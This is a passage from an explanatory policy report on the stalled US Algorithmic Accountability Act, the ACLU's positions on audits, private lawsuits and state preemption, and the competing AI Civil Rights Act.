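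But the FTC would still have to find companies that wrongly decided the law did not apply to them, a task New York's department handled badly. Bad assessments would also be harder for outsiders to spot under the bill, because only the government would be sure to see them. Researchers were able to expose the flaws in New York's audits because employers had to publish the results.

### Would private lawsuits help?

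The ACLU's other main demand is the right to sue, and Illinois offers a better example of it than New York's audits. An Illinois law on fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data lets people sue companies that violate it. The ACLU used that law against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and in 2022 won a settlement that required the company to follow the Illinois rules nationwide. Private plaintiffs can therefore change a company's behaviour without waiting for a regulator.

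Lawsuits over impact assessments might be harder to win than lawsuits over faceprints. A rule against collecting someone's faceprint without consent is fairly clear, but in a case about an impact assessment, a court would have to decide whether a company had tested its software well enough or made a genuine attempt to reduce a harm. With fixed damages, the plaintiff would not have to prove a financial loss but would still have to prove the violation.

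A right to sue would also be of little use without direct notice, because a rejected applicant could not learn from the bill's repository that software had scored her application.

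## Why has the bill stalled, and what has the ACLU backed instead?

The Algorithmic Accountability Act has stalled in committee every time it has been introduced, with no recorded hearing or vote. The committees' leaders do not seem to have explained why, so the causes must partly be inferred. The most likely ones are that no Republicans joined the bill and that Congress preferred to address algorithms in broader privacy bills. The ACLU has urged Congress to pass a stronger bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, and has opposed federal limits on state AI laws.

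### The bill's record in Congress

Sponsors have introduced four versions of the bill, each in both chambers. The Senate sent every version to its Commerce Committee, and the House sent every version to its Energy and Commerce Committee. A committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing, and most bills never get one.

| Version | Senate bill | House bill | Party control | Last recorded action |
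|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | S. 1108, led by Wyden | H.R. 2231, 32 Democrats | Republican Senate, Democratic House | Sent to House subcommittee, 11 April 2019 |
| 2022 | S. 3572, 10 sponsors | H.R. 6580, 40 Democrats | Democrats in both | Sent to House subcommittee, 4 February 2022 |
| 2023 | S. 2892, 12 Democrats | H.R. 5628, led by Clarke | Democratic Senate, Republican House | Sent to House subcommittee, 22 September 2023 |
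| 2025 | S. 2164, 8 Democrats | H.R. 5511, 29 Democrats | Republicans in both | Sent to House committee, 19 September 2025 |

The totals include the lead sponsor, and none of the sponsors counted is a Republican. The totals for the 2019 House bill and the 2023 Senate bill come from LegiScan. Those for the two 2022 bills come from LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) and The Lobby News' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), and those for the latest bills come from LegisLetter's *S. 2164* (2026) and *H.R. 5511* (2026).

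Neither of the 2025 bills had left its first committee by mid-2026, and no later action was known as of early December. The U.S. Congress record shows that all seven of Wyden's cosponsors joined on the day he introduced the Senate bill. No one else joined over the following year.

Both bills will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce the text, but it will get new numbers, need new cosponsors and start again in committee.

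### Which explanations fit the record?

Republican control explains only part of the bill's failure. Democrats led the committees that received four of the eight bills: the House committee in 2019, both committees in 2022 and the Senate committee in 2023. None of those committees took up the bill.

The lack of Republican support mattered more in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats had 50 seats in 2022, so a committee chair with limited time had good reason to pass over a bill with no Republican sponsors. That doesn't explain why the bill stalled in the House, where Democrats could have passed it without Republican votes.

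The bill doesn't seem to have been a priority for most Democrats either. Its 40 House sponsors in 2022 were fewer than a fifth of House Democrats. In 2026 LegisLetter found that only 2 of the 13 Democrats on the Senate committee and 5 of the 24 on the House committee had cosponsored it. Members can vote for a bill they haven't cosponsored, so this is evidence of low priority rather than opposition.

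The Republican-controlled Senate will pass technology regulation that its members support. In March 2026, it passed the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected.

Clarke's bill probably stalled in 2022 largely because it was competing with broader privacy bills. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had held the bill since February. In July, the committee voted 53–2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have required large data companies to assess their algorithms. Committee members were evidently willing to require these assessments, but they backed them in a privacy bill with Republican support. No chair is on record as saying that one bill displaced the other, and the privacy bill never became law.

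### Objections to the bill, and Clarke's replies

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of AI, objected to the 2019 bill because it would hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A biased loan officer can do as much harm as a biased algorithm, and a rule that burdens only algorithms could discourage companies from switching to one even when it would be fairer.

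This objection is reasonable, but it is weaker against the later versions, which require an account of the process being replaced. That would at least give the software's defenders a comparison. A company that relies entirely on human judgement still wouldn't have to assess anything. The sponsors could answer that one flawed program can repeat the same mistake across thousands of decisions.

Cost and scope are related concerns, because a vendor with $5 million in annual receipts is not a large company, and under the Senate text even a simple scoring formula could trigger an assessment. Companies may also worry about giving regulators evidence against themselves. Trey Causey, head of responsible AI at the job site Indeed, told Axios in 2024 that he favoured transparency, but that companies acting in good faith needed time to fix problems, or fear of immediate consequences would discourage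 them from testing. He also pointed out that testing for bias requires personal data, which companies may not be allowed to collect under privacy rules.

Axios also asked whether AI companies would be willing to disclose details of their systems, since transparency rules for social media had met objections under the First Amendment, which can limit the government's power to compel speech. Clarke replied that existing civil rights laws put the bill in a good position in debates over free speech and proprietary information. She also said there had been no significant pushback as the sponsors revised the bill.

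Civil rights law supports Clarke in establishing that Congress can forbid discrimination, but it doesn't settle whether Congress can make a company write a report about its own product. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a block on a California rule that made online businesses report on the risk of children seeing harmful content. The court objected to making companies give opinions about speech, but suggested that reports on other kinds of risk might be acceptable. The bill would probably be easier to defend, because a report on how often landlords reject Black applicants based on a rental score is closer to a fact about a product. The trade-secret objection is weaker, because the public would see few details of any assessment.

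It isn't clear that these objections stopped the bill. Clarke had an interest in playing down the opposition, but her remark about pushback could well be accurate, since companies have little need to fight a bill that no committee has scheduled.

Clarke told Axios that she would use a new House task force on AI to build support. In its final report, the task force recognised that AI systems can discriminate because of their design, their training data or their users' mistakes. The ACLU welcomed this but called for "more concrete action" on civil rights and for states to keep their authority to go further. Clarke's next version of the bill, in 2025, still attracted no Republicans.

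### The fight over the American Privacy Rights Act

The American Privacy Rights Act was the next broad privacy bill to include rules on algorithms. In 2024, its drafters removed those rules, cutting civil rights protections and provisions on auditing algorithms from Section 113.

On 25 June 2024, the ACLU, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and their allies wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asking it to postpone its planned session on the bill. They complained that the drafters had made the cuts without consulting the groups concerned, and said "the bill should not advance" unless the committee restored the provisions.

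The committee cancelled the session two days later. The letter may have helped, but House Republican leaders also objected to the bill, so the ACLU and its allies can't claim sole credit.

The letter is good evidence that the ACLU cares a lot about algorithm audits, since it was prepared to hold up a national privacy law over them. The ACLU's view of the Algorithmic Accountability Act is hard to infer from the letter, because an organisation can oppose removing protections from one bill without supporting a separate bill with weaker ones.

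### The AI Civil Rights Act

Clarke also leads the House version of the AI Civil Rights Act, and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts leads the Senate version. The bill first appeared in September 2024 and stalled in committee, as Hansen reported for the technology news site MeriTalk. Its sponsors reintroduced it in December 2025. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation was again circulating in Congress at the time, according to Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025). The U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) lists 21 cosponsors for the House bill, H.R. 6356, all of them Democrats.

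The ACLU of Oregon, a state affiliate, wrote on its website that the ACLU "strongly urges Congress to pass this bill." The statement presents this as the position of the ACLU as a whole and quotes Cody Venzke of the national organisation in support of the bill.

*Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, from the senator's office, includes the ACLU of Massachusetts but not the national ACLU, even though the national organisation supports the bill. Because a sponsor's list can omit a supporter in this way, the ACLU's absence from the Algorithmic Accountability Act's lists is slightly weaker evidence that it doesn't support that bill, although those lists don't include any ACLU affiliate either.

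The main difference between the two bills is that the AI Civil Rights Act would ban discriminatory results. The draft House text of September 2025 would bar companies from selling or using an algorithm that "causes or contributes to a disparate impact" in important decisions about people's lives. If an algorithm produced different results for different groups, the company would have to show that this was necessary for a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory purpose. Even then, the practice would be illegal if an alternative could serve the same purpose with less disparity.

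The AI Civil Rights Act's ban would apply both to developers, who make or substantially modify an algorithm, and to deployers, who use it commercially. The Algorithmic Accountability Act also covers many suppliers and users, but the AI Civil Rights Act sets no minimum size for either. It would extend the FTC's authority to banks, airlines and non-profit organisations, and it covers criminal justice, elections and government benefits. It is narrower than the Senate's Algorithmic Accountability Act in one respect, because it applies only to AI and techniques of similar complexity. A simple points formula might not be covered unless the FTC added it by rule.

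Under the audit rules, a company first judges for itself whether its algorithm could plausibly cause harm. If it decides so, it must hire an independent auditor before selling or using the algorithm. After deployment, the company using it must check every year for actual harm and bring in an auditor if it finds any. The auditor must have had no part in developing or using the algorithm, and must not work for the companies concerned or have a financial stake in them, apart from the audit fee.

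These rules come much closer to what the ACLU wants than the Algorithmic Accountability Act does, but a company that finds no plausible harm never has to hire an auditor. New York's experience is a reason to worry about this weakness. The company would have to explain its finding to the FTC, so the FTC would at least know which companies to question, which New York's regulator often did not. The FTC would also publish the full evaluations, with trade secrets and personal data removed.

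Individuals could sue for three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The $15,000 minimum is 15 times the maximum in the debt-collection law that Guliani cited as a model in 2019. They would first have to notify the FTC and their state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to decide whether to join the case. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed before the dispute to keep it out of court.

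Under the AI Civil Rights Act, the applicant whom a landlord rejected for scoring 54 would be entitled to a short notice about the score if it came from a machine-learning system. The notice could be given to her directly or posted on the landlord's website. If the cut-off rejected Black applicants twice as often as white ones, she could sue both the landlord and the vendor, and they would have to justify the difference. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would not ban unjustified differences of this kind or give her the right to sue.

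The ACLU of Oregon gave practical reasons for wanting the ban. People who bring disparate-impact claims need statistics about the algorithm, but companies may withhold the data as a trade secret. Some civil rights laws don't let individuals bring such claims, and the Trump administration has been retreating from disparate impact in its own enforcement.

The stronger bill is unlikely to be easier to pass. It has the same partisan problem as the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and companies have more reason to fight a ban enforced through lawsuits than a requirement to file reports.

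### Defending state AI laws

With both federal bills stalled, the ACLU has worked hard to protect the states' power to act. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a budget package that would require states to accept a moratorium on state AI regulation as a condition of federal broadband funding. The moratorium expressly covered automated decision systems.

Venzke (2025) wrote to senators for the ACLU on 30 June, urging them to vote for an amendment from Markey and Senator Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium. He argued that the moratorium would undermine state protections against discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment, and that state laws would be a foundation for later federal ones. The ACLU would also count the vote in its public ratings of senators. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1.

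The ACLU objected again that summer when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The ACLU said the plan "thwarts the decision of Congress to not preempt state laws" and would be a step backward for civil rights.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a milder proposal in 2026. Kelley (2026) reported on 4 June, in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, that their draft would displace state AI laws for three years. The ACLU opposed it too, warning that it would largely stop states from regulating AI developers and could block privacy, anti-discrimination and safety laws. Jina John, an ACLU senior policy counsel, said states had done most of the work of protecting people from AI while Congress largely had not.

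This position is compatible with both the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the AI Civil Rights Act because each would leave stronger state laws in place.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (July 2026) contains many of the same demands, but the ACLU did not sign it. The signatories asked for independent audits, disparate-impact liability, a private right of action and no preemption. They sent Clarke a copy but named neither of her bills. The ACLU's absence is not a sign that it disagreed, since it could have had any number of reasons for not signing.

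### Prospects after the 2026 elections

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported three days after the election that they were preparing many new AI bills. No announced plan to reintroduce either the Algorithmic Accountability Act or the AI Civil Rights Act had come to light by early December. Reintroduction still seems likely, because Clarke and Wyden have brought back the Algorithmic Accountability Act in every Congress since 2019, sometimes more than a year after the Congress began.

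Markey has kept algorithmic bias on his agenda. In July he announced a package with bills on biased algorithms, data centres, chatbots and workplace surveillance (Stan, 2026, *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*). By 7 December his plan had six parts, one of them civil rights (Saxena, 2026, *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey Now Has a 6-Part Agenda*).

Both bills would have to compete for attention with newer concerns about AI. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which has received every Senate version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

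Even a bill that passed both chambers would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter regulation. If so, the Algorithmic Accountability Act has a somewhat better chance than the AI Civil Rights Act, but it would still need Republican votes, which it has never had.
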